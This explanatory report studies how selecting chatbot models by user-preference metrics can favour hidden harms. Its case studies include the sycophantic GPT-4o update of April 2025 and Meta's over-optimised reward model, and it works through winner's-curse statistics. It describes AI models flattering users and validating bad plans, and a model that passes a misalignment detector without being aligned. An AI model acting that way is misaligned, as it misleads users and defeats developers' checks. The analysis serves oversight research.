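# How choosing among candidate models by user preference can select for hidden harms

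## How one chatbot version is chosen from many, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. The company behind the chatbot revises that model every few months, often under the same public name, and for each revision it trains more candidate versions than it will release. Engineers compare the candidates on tests with known answers, on safety tests and by hand. The company then usually serves one or more leading candidates to a small share of its users and looks at which version people rate higher or return to more often. Finally, it releases one candidate to all users.

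Asking users is a sensible way to find out whether a product is useful to them, but it can favor a candidate with a hidden harm, meaning a harm that the metrics behind the choice either miss or count as a benefit. The usual example is sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Someone who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may well press the thumbs-up button and come back the next day. If some candidates flatter more than others, and users respond to flattery in this way, a company that releases the top scorer will tend to release a model that flatters, even if nobody there wants one.

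In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a version of GPT-4o that had done well with test users, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. This is the best-documented failure of its kind, but it is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Where the candidates come from

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but leaves it poor at conversation, so the developer turns it into an assistant through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem of the April release, describes its version of this second phase. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes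 responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. The resulting model depends on the relative weights of these signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response.

Developers have no theory for working out the right weights, the right amount of each kind of data, or when to stop, so they experiment. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one example. The team trained the same model at several learning rates (the size of each update step) and used a suite of benchmarks to pick the best checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They then put informal "vibe-test" questions to each of those checkpoints and took the answers into account in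 the final choice. For one stage, the final model was a weighted average of two checkpoints.

In data experiments described in the same report, the team took a small base mixture of training data, added one category of examples at a time, and trained a separate model on each combination. Adding examples in which the model follows precise instructions raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Candidates that differ by one category of training examples can therefore differ in several traits, including traits that nobody meant to change.

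According to OpenAI's post-mortem, its engineers also test many small adjustments to training independently, then combine them into one updated model and evaluate that model for launch. So a "candidate" can be a checkpoint or a whole training recipe, and some of the choosing happens before any complete model exists.

### How companies narrow the field

OpenAI lists four kinds of review that a finished candidate model goes through before release. Offline evaluations test the model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, without any users involved. Safety evaluations check whether the model meets a required standard. At the time of the April release, the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. In expert spot checks, which the company calls "vibe checks",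 experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. The last stage is a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares their average outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the models.

The most detailed public description of such a pipeline is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers fifteen successive versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each development cycle produces a set of checkpoints. The team scores them offline on public benchmarks and on how often they show unwanted behaviour, such as needless refusals or a preachy tone. It deploys only models that pass automated safety evaluation and a review by red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. Meta then runs a seven-day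 A/B test of every model update and every promising change of recipe, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch raised engagement over the previous version.

None of the response metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures sycophancy. One of them is the share of responses with positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60% over the fifteen versions. They count this rise as an improvement, and it may well be one, but the share would rise whether the model became warmer or more flattering.

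Slingshot AI, a smaller company that runs the mental-health chatbot Ash, uses an explicit rule to choose among system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe the rule in *SAGE*. The candidates are prompts for a model whose weights stay the same, but the logic of the choice is the same as when choosing among models. In each cycle, the company tests up to three new clinician-reviewed prompts against the current one for about 48 hours. The team first rejects any prompt that does worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy. It then promotes the remaining prompt with the largest gain in next-day return over the current one, or keeps the current prompt if none shows a gain.

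### What the users' scores measure

A preference metric is a score taken from users' behaviour or ratings. Three are common.

The most obvious measure is the thumbs-up rate, the share of user ratings that are positive. It reflects approval directly, but each rating covers only one response, and the rate leaves out users who don't rate.

In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two responses to the same message and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means the two models are tied. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran such comparisons on live traffic for two weeks in November 2025 while it quietly rolled out early builds of its Grok 4.1 model. Users did not know which model had written which response, and they preferred the new model's response 64.78% of the time.

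Return rate is the share of users who come back within a set period, typically a day, a week or a month. Meta's version, which Nie and colleagues call engagement breadth, takes the fraction of periods in the test week in which each user was active and averages this over all users in the arm. They also report engagement depth, the average total engagement among users who engaged at all. The published result is the lift:

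lift (%) = 100 × (average in the test arm ÷ average in the control arm − 1)

The strongest of Meta's models gained 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth needs careful interpretation because it excludes users who never engaged. A model that drove away its lightest users would raise the average among those who remained, even if nobody used it more.

All of these are short-horizon metrics, which the company records within the days or weeks of a test. Zhu and colleagues say they optimise for next-day return rather than a clinical measure, such as the change in a standard depression questionnaire, because the software logs return automatically. Questionnaires burden users, and the people who stop answering bias the results. They also cite evidence that users of Ash who engage more improve more on that questionnaire. This is a reasonable argument for the proxy on average, but it does not establish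 that a change which raises return also raises improvement, since people who are getting better for other reasons may use the product more.

OpenAI adopted such metrics gradually. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than forty current and former employees, report that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that colleagues found this controversial and asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, whether users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI defends this choice in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for.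 The company says it tracks return because people come back to a useful product, but people also come back to a product that flatters them.

### Training on a signal and selecting by it

A company can use thumbs-up ratings in two ways. It can train on them, making them one of the reward signals, so that every update pushes the model toward whatever earns a thumbs-up. Or it can use them only to choose which candidate model to keep, without changing any of the candidates. People often call both "optimising for engagement", but they have different effects.

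MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example using a test for misalignment, meaning that a model's aims differ from its developers'. The same arithmetic applies to other traits. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models a developer trains are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who trains models at random and keeps one that passes raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to do so, training will probably find that change. Nearly every model will then pass, and the chance stays near 10%. MacDermott concedes that the claim about training is an intuition, while the claim about selection follows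 from Bayes' rule.

Meta's twelfth version looks like a real example. Nie and colleagues could not train on engagement directly, because it is a statistic about many users and provides no gradient. They instead used a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people will prefer, and trained version 12 too hard against it. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred the new version to the old one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. In the A/B test, however, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply. The engagement metric, which the team had not trained on, revealed a fault that the reward model's score had hidden. This supports testing with users, and the problems described elsewhere in this report are not a reason to ignore them.

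A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that neither use is always the safer one. Both work through a single equation. In odds form, for any trait and any test,

odds of the trait among models that pass = odds of the trait among all models trained × (chance that a model with the trait passes ÷ chance that a model without it passes)

Selection does not change the first factor but takes advantage of the second. Training can change both, so whether training helps depends on which factor it changes more.

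Selecting models by user preference may favor a trait that nobody wants. In a hypothetical example, one candidate in five is markedly sycophantic, and such a candidate is twice as likely as the others to be the one users prefer. Selection then moves the odds of releasing a sycophantic model from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the chance from 20% to 33%. If training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had already raised the share of sycophantic candidates to three in five, the same selection step would raise the chance from 60% to 75%. Selection accounts for all of the increase in the first case, but training accounts for most of it in the second. An outsider who saw only the released model could not tell which case had occurred.

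Selection is also limited to the existing candidates. If all of them flatter users to the same degree, the chosen model will flatter that much whether it is picked by user preference or by a better rule.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after it withdrew the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of that update with slightly different recipes, aiming for gains in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI then tested, on some of its users, the handful that scored highest on evaluations of intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

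HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A member of that team said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. HH had passed OpenAI's evaluations and pleased its test users, so the only grounds for holding it back were the impressions of some expert testers. OpenAI decided to launch it because of the positive signals from users, which the company later called "the wrong call".

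The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Complaints came at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about a day. That version, known as GG, dated from late March and was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

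By OpenAI's account, its review missed the problem because it lacked the measurements to detect it. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide launches tracked sycophancy. Research on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the deployment process, and the A/B test's signals were not detailed enough to show the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was technically possible. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems of this kind block a launch.

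The two accounts do not quite agree on what the human testers noticed. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had noticed a harm that the metrics did not show. The programmer Simon Willison drew a similar conclusion even from OpenAI's account. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as the post-mortem, Willison (2025) judged that the company's biggest miss was letting its evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks.

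### What went wrong in training

OpenAI used users' approval in training the April update, as well as in choosing among the finished candidates. The update added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company looked for the cause and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

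It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs feedback was. In its post-mortem, the company presents the thumbs signal as an addition in this update, and Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not used the data this way before. But in its first statement, the company describes thumbs feedback as part of how it teaches its models in general, and says that this update focused too much on short-term feedback. Perhaps thumbs data had played a smaller or less direct part until then.

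According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A simple calculation shows how this could happen with reward signals. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and a team adds a new signal with a weight of 0.25, the primary signal keeps 80% of the total weight, which may be enough to limit flattery. If three teams each add such a signal, the primary signal's share falls to 57%, which may not be enough. OpenAI has not published its weights, and some of the changes were not reward signals, so this only illustrates the mechanism. But it does show that a team can have good evidence for each change and still know little about their combined effect.

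Combining the changes may explain where the sycophancy came from, but it does not explain why OpenAI released the model. The company also evaluated the combined version, offline and with users, and it looked good in those tests too.

### How much of the failure came from the choice

Several facts about the case are reasonably well established. A model with a serious behavioural fault did well with test users, according to both the company and its employees. The metrics used to decide on the release did not penalize the fault. The company's own experts warned it about the model, but it released the model anyway because of those metrics. These facts are enough to show that relying on a preference metric can lead a company to release a harmful model.

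The available evidence doesn't show that the metric picked the harmful model over better ones, because OpenAI has never published how sycophantic the other finalists were. It also hasn't published the number of candidates, the size or length of the A/B test, or the margin by which HH won. The claim that there were a handful of finalists comes only from the newspaper's reporting. The post-mortem describes an A/B test of a model the company already believes to be an improvement, and mentions no rivals. Some of the missing records may still become public. In June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to users, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that a subpoena from New York's attorney general covers both user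 engagement and sycophancy.

With those records the question would have a definite form. Take any measure of harm, such as the share of test conversations in which a model endorses a bad plan. The change in harm from the old version to the new one splits into two parts:

harm of the winner − harm of the old version = (average harm of the finalists − harm of the old version) + (harm of the winner − average harm of the finalists)

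The increase in a harmful behavior from the old version to the new one has two parts. Training and earlier screening account for the difference between the old version and the finalists' average, and the final choice accounts for the difference between that average and the winner. Suppose the old version endorses bad plans in 10% of conversations, four finalists do so in 16, 18, 20 and 30%, and the one at 30% wins. The finalists average 21%, so training and screening account for 11 points of the increase and the final choice for 9. If the finalists had instead been at 29, 30, 30 and 31%, and one at 30% had won, the increase would still be 20 points, but the final choice would have contributed none of it. The public record on GPT-4o is compatible with either case. The finding about overweighted feedback somewhat favors the second, if the finalists shared that reward signal, but nobody outside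 the company knows whether they did.

Even complete data on a single release could not settle the matter, because the second bracket can be positive by chance. If users' scores were unrelated to sycophancy, the winner would sometimes be worse than the average finalist and sometimes better, and over many releases the differences would cancel out. Selection counts as a cause of harm here only if the bracket is positive on average. How much of such a failure comes from choosing the top scorer depends on how much the candidates differ in harm and how closely those differences follow users' scores. It also depends on how far the scores reflect the candidates themselves, since a version can come first partly because users like it more and partly because it was lucky.

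## The winner's curse: why the best score overstates the best model

A candidate's measured score is its true value plus noise. The true value is the score it would get if the company could test it on every user indefinitely. The noise comes mainly from random assignment, since one group happens to get a few more people who would have come back the next day anyway. Noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, so a company that tests one candidate and reports the result will be right on average.

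That changes when the company tests several candidates and reports the highest score. The winning candidate has usually had better luck than most, so its score tends to be too high. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises even if every measurement is honest and careful, and even if the company picks the right candidate.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the company that pays most for an oil field is often the one that most overestimated the oil. In a 2006 paper, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related problem, which they called the optimizer's curse. They considered a firm that pays consultants perhaps $50,000 to rank its options, when finding the options' true values might cost millions. Even if each estimate is unbiased, a firm that always takes the top-ranked option should expect to be disappointed. The statistician Andrew Gelman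 published a similar analysis a year later, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". In his 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, he attributes the paper's three citations in twenty years to its dry title.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. It compares the winner with the truly best candidate, which may or may not be the same one. The winner's true value can't be higher than the best candidate's true value, and the winner's measured score can't be lower than the best candidate's measured score. Therefore

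winner's measured score − winner's true value ≥ best candidate's measured score − best candidate's true value

The right-hand side is the noise in the score of one fixed candidate, which averages zero, so the left-hand side must average zero or more. The proof assumes only that each score is right on average. The noise can otherwise have any distribution, and that distribution can differ between candidates.

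### How large the bias is

The simplest case to calculate is the one in which all K candidates are equally good. Let their common true value be μ, and let the noise in each score be independent and normally distributed with standard error σ, which is the typical size of the noise. The highest of K standard normal draws is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over that density gives

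expected score of the winner = μ + m(K) × σ, where m(K) = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

and φ is the normal density. The factor m(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws.

| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum, m(K) | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |

The last column is a common approximation. The highest of K draws should fall near the point that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K, and that point is roughly √(2 ln K) because the normal density falls off like e^(−x²/2). The approximation grows at the right rate, but it is well above the exact value for any number of candidates a company is likely to test.

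Suppose a company tests ten candidates on 60,000 users each, and every candidate has the same true next-day return rate of 40%. The standard error of each measured rate is 0.2 percentage points. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the top candidate will show an average return rate of 40.31%. If the company compares it with the old version, which also has a true rate of 40%, the apparent gain will average 0.31 points, or a lift of about 0.8%, even though the true gain is zero.

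The number of candidates matters more than the table suggests, because the candidates usually have to share the available users. If the company splits 600,000 test users between two candidates, each score has a standard error of 0.09 points and the winner's expected inflation is 0.05 points. If it splits the same users among fifty candidates, the standard error rises to 0.45 points and the expected inflation to about 1 point. The inflation grows twentyfold because m(K) quadruples and the standard error grows fivefold.

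Noise that affects all the candidates equally does not cause a winner's curse. Smith and Winkler, in the pages that Ben-Haim reproduces, imagine two equally good options, each of which an analyst is equally likely to rate too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one rating will be too high 75% of the time, so the top rating overstates the value on average. If the errors always go in the same direction, the top rating is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. A public holiday during an A/B test causes this kind of shared error, since it lowers the return rate for every candidate. But if the company tests its candidates in different weeks, the holiday affects only one of them and can change which one wins.

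### When the candidates really differ

Real candidates are not equally good, and the bias shrinks as the differences between them grow. It also becomes necessary to say what the winner's score should be compared with. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people often run together:

- The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus the winner's own true value.
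- The global winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus the true value of the truly best candidate.
- Regret is the true value of the truly best candidate minus the true value of the winner.

It follows from the definitions that

selective curse − global curse = regret

Suppose candidate A has a true return rate of 40.2% and candidate B has a true rate of 40.0%, but the test measures 40.1% for A and 40.5% for B. The company releases B. B's score is 0.5 points above its own true rate (the selective curse) and 0.3 points above A's true rate (the global curse). The regret is 0.2 points, which is what users lose because the company didn't choose A.

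These quantities are easy to confuse, and Smith and Winkler may have confused them in their own figures. In their 2006 paper, they simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and reported how the expected disappointment falls as the gap between neighbouring options grows. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced most of those figures because of an error in the simulation. For a gap of one standard error, for example, they corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors. They don't describe the error further, but the old figures match the global curse for this setup and the corrected ones match the selective curse. If that was the error, the difference between the two sets is the regret.

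| Gap between neighbours, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best | Selective curse (corrected figures) | Global curse (original figures) | Regret (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

When the gap is one standard error, the company picks the best option nearly three times in four, but the selective curse is still more than 60% of its size when the options are identical. So a company can have good reason to believe it chose the right model and still overestimate how much better it is.

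The selective curse matters to a company that wants to know what users will get after the release. In simulations, Berman and colleagues find that it is largest when samples are small, outcomes are noisy and candidates are nearly tied. Near-ties are probably common in a mature product because, as they point out, most challengers are likely to make no difference once a firm has optimised its current version.

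The bias also depends on which candidate won. *MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025), a paper on designing experiments with several treatments, derives the bias separately for each possible winner. Suppose two candidates' scores each have a standard error of 0.2 points, and their true values differ by 0.28 points. The better one wins 84% of the time, and its score is then about 0.04 points too high on average. When the worse one wins, its score is about 0.22 points too high on average, because it needed a lot of luck to win. The score is therefore most inflated when the company has chosen the worse model, and the company can't tell when that has happened.

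Regret behaves quite differently from the bias in the score. Berman and colleagues give a formula for two candidates:

expected regret = d × Φ(−d ÷ s)

where d is the true gap between the candidates and s is the standard error of the measured difference. A small gap costs little when the company gets it wrong, and with a large gap it rarely does. In between, expected regret never exceeds 0.17 × s. If each score has a standard error of 0.2 points, s is 0.28 and the expected regret is at most 0.05 points. For minimising regret, Berman and colleagues recommend simply choosing the highest score. The winner's curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winner's score, but it is not much of a reason to pick a different candidate, at least if the score measures what the company cares about.

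### A single candidate is enough

A company can have the same problem without comparing several candidates if it releases only changes that pass a test. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) studied this at Airbnb, which launched features that showed significant gains in experiments. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, adding up the measured effects of only the significant experiments overstates the total, and Lee and Shen propose estimators that correct for this.

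Suppose a team tests sixty changes. Each truly raises the return rate by 0.2 points, and each measured gain has a standard error of 0.2 points. The team keeps a change if its measured gain is statistically significant at the usual level, which requires about 0.39 points. Around ten of the sixty will pass, with an average measured gain of 0.5 points. If the effects add up, the team would report a total improvement of 5 points when the true total is 2. Amazon's *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) describes how inflated totals can also lead a large company to send money and staff to the wrong product groups.

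The same may be true of the changes that OpenAI combined in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If OpenAI chose each change because it tested well, the sum of the measured gains overstated the update's actual gain, even if the changes didn't interact.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about the winner's curse in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two chatbots' scores determines how often one is expected to beat the other. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%. Developers could test unreleased variants on the site under code names and make only one public.

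In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much of this testing went on by sampling about 5,900 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

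As an experiment, they also submitted the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, under different names and without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. A developer who published only the better result would have gained several places by luck alone.

The scores had margins of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of roughly 11 points, and the scores of two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The experiment confirms that noise can change a model's rank where many models are close together, but it doesn't show more noise than the published margins implied. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the same objection, noting that the intervals overlap (it gives the lower score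 as 1054).

The larger disagreement is over how much a developer gains by testing many variants and keeping the best. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures, even in their revised paper. A summary box gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from twenty. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after fifty variants and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, objects that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants differ.

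The appendix to the revised paper largely settles this, because it covers identical and differing variants separately. For identical variants, 3,000 votes give a standard error of 6.34 points. Singh and colleagues multiply this by √(2 ln 50), which is 2.80, and get a bias of 17.7 points. The exact factor for fifty draws is 2.25, which gives a bias of 14 points. LMArena's figure of 11 comes from a simulation based on real Arena data, so a difference of a few points is not surprising. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the effect of pure luck, which is equivalent to a 52% win rate against an equally good model.

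If the variants really differ, the gain is larger, and most of it remains when new people vote. Singh and colleagues take a case in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and calculate that the best of fifty would score about 56 points above the average variant. Using the exact factor instead of their approximation gives 47. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 are a true difference, so new voters would also prefer the winner. Singh and colleagues call the whole amount selection bias because the published model no longer represents the family it came from. LMArena replies that a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model.

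LMArena has the stronger statistical argument. A score that correctly predicts how new voters will respond isn't inflated, however many variants the developer rejected. Singh and colleagues still have a reasonable complaint about fairness, because a developer who can choose among 27 variants has an advantage over one who submits a single model. LMArena says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena also plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in after release.

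Neither side addresses what voters reward. On Chatbot Arena, a "better" model is one that is more likely to win a vote. If a variant wins votes by flattering people, its lead is a true difference in LMArena's sense, and collecting new votes will not remove it.

### What noise does to a release decision

Luck alone doesn't make harmful candidates more likely to win. If users like all the finalists equally, the winner is effectively chosen at random, so the final choice adds no harm on average over many releases. This assumes that a candidate's luck in the user test is unrelated to how harmful it is, which random assignment of users should ensure.

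But noise inflates the benefit that a company weighs against a harm. Suppose that ten new candidates all carry the same small harm compared with the old version, and none of them raises next-day return. The company will accept the harm if return rises by at least 0.2 points. If each score, including the old version's, has a standard error of 0.2 points, the best of the ten will appear to meet this threshold about two times in three, compared with about one time in four if the company had tested only one candidate. When that happens, the company accepts a harm for no benefit, although noise hasn't led it to choose a more harmful candidate, since all ten are equally harmful.

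If the company picks the winner by users' scores and measures harm in a separate test, the winner's user score tends to be too high, but its measured harm is right on average, because luck in the harm test played no part in the choice. Weighing the two therefore favours release more than it should. If the company instead picks the candidate that looks safest, the safety score tends to make the winner look safer than it is. For example, if ten candidates each endorse bad plans in 10% of conversations and each is tested on 400 conversations, the lowest measured rate will be about 7.7% on average.

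Noise can also cause a company to change its product without improving it. Suppose Slingshot AI, which promotes the new prompt with the largest gain in return, tests three that are exactly as good as the current one. If any positive difference counts as a gain, the company will replace its current prompt three times out of four.

The winner's curse matters less as the test gets larger. If five candidates each go to a million users, and half of those users return the next day, each score has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, and the winner's score is inflated by about 0.06 points on average. Those five million users would have been only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. A company with that many users can nearly eliminate the effect of luck on an average return rate. If harmful candidates still score higher on its preference metric release after release, users probably do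 prefer something about them.

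## What can be said about a model after it has been selected

After choosing a candidate, a company usually wants to report how good it is and how certain that figure is, and the standard tool is a confidence interval. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured score, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 90% of tests. That rate applies to a candidate the company named before it saw the data, but not to whichever candidate scored highest, because luck helped decide which one that was.

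Selective inference is the branch of statistics that seeks conclusions that remain valid when the same data were used to choose the question. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review the field and use the problem of the winner as their main example. They simulated 100 equally good candidates 2,000 times, picked the top scorer each time, and built an ordinary 90% confidence interval around its score. The interval contained the winner's true value in 0.85% of the simulations.

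This result is easy to check by hand. The interval fails whenever the top score is more than 1.645 standard errors too high. Each score stays below that threshold with probability 0.95, so all K scores do with probability 0.95^K. That probability is 0.6% for 100 candidates, 60% for ten, and 77% for five. With two candidates, the interval still succeeds 90% of the time, because the winner's score is too high more often than usual but almost never too low.

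The problem shrinks when one candidate is clearly the best. When Neufeld and colleagues put one of the 100 candidates 3.5 standard errors ahead of the rest, the ordinary interval succeeded 78% of the time. This rose to 89% with a lead of 7 standard errors.

### Two kinds of coverage

An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. For a winner there are two ways to define this:

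- Unconditional coverage: the interval contains the winner's true value at least 90% of the time, averaged over all the candidates that might have won.
- Conditional coverage: for every candidate k, the interval contains k's true value at least 90% of the time among the tests that k wins.

Conditional coverage is the stronger requirement, because an interval that is right 90% of the time for each possible winner is also right 90% of the time overall.

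An interval can be right often enough overall but wrong too often when certain candidates win, as Neufeld and colleagues show with the Bonferroni correction. This method widens every interval until, at least 90% of the time, all of them are right at once. They gave one candidate a lead of 4 standard errors over all the others. The Bonferroni interval for the winner was right 98.3% of the time overall, above the required 90%. It was right essentially every time the best candidate won, but only 81.1% of the time when another candidate won. Judging from their figures, another candidate won in about one test in eleven. The ordinary interval was never right in those cases, because an inferior candidate needs so much luck to win.

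### Wider intervals, conditional intervals and a hybrid

The Bonferroni correction is one of several methods that produce simultaneous intervals, a set of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain their true values. If they all do, the winner's interval does too, however the company picked the winner. The company therefore doesn't need to describe its selection rule, but the intervals are wider. With ten candidates, a 90% Bonferroni interval extends 2.58 standard errors each way instead of 1.645.

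Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* that such intervals are inefficient because they are still centred on the winner's inflated score and have to be wide enough to compensate. In the paper's simulations, a method that corrected the centre gave narrower intervals than even the best possible interval centred on the raw score. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, reduce the inefficiency by concentrating the correction on the winner and the candidates with scores close to it.

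Conditioning corrects the centre of the interval directly. Suppose the winner scored 40.5% and the runner-up 40.4%. The winner had to score above 40.4% to win, so its score comes from a normal distribution cut off below 40.4%. For each possible true value, the method calculates the probability of a score of 40.5% or more, given that the score had to exceed 40.4%. The 90% interval consists of the true values for which this probability is between 5% and 95%.

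This gives exact conditional coverage if the scores are normally distributed with known standard errors. When the winner is far ahead, the cut-off hardly matters and the interval is close to the ordinary one. When the lead is small, the interval can be extremely wide. A candidate with a very low true value would rarely score above 40.4%, but when it did, its score would usually be only slightly higher, so a narrow win can't rule out a very low true value. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of such intervals is infinite.

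Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, combine the two approaches in a "hybrid" interval. They first compute a simultaneous interval at a very high confidence level. They then condition on the candidate having won and on its true value lying inside that interval, with a small adjustment for the chance that it doesn't. The hybrid interval is never wider than the first interval.

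The table compares the methods in a hypothetical test of ten candidates. The winner's measured return rate is 40.5%, each score has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and all the intervals are at the 90% level. The hybrid starts from a 99% simultaneous interval.

| Runner-up's score | Ordinary | Bonferroni | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.90% | 40.17 to 40.83 | 39.98 to 41.02 | 40.16 to 40.83 | 40.15 to 40.84 |
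| 40.40% | 40.17 to 40.83 | 39.98 to 41.02 | 39.28 to 40.79 | 39.85 to 40.80 |
| 40.48% | 40.17 to 40.83 | 39.98 to 41.02 | 34.51 to 40.59 | 39.84 to 40.61 |

The hybrid does well in all three rows, but it guarantees only unconditional coverage. Zrnic and Fithian point out that it relies on normality and does not fully return to the ordinary interval even when the winner is obvious. Berman and colleagues found that its intervals were wider than necessary in their simulations.

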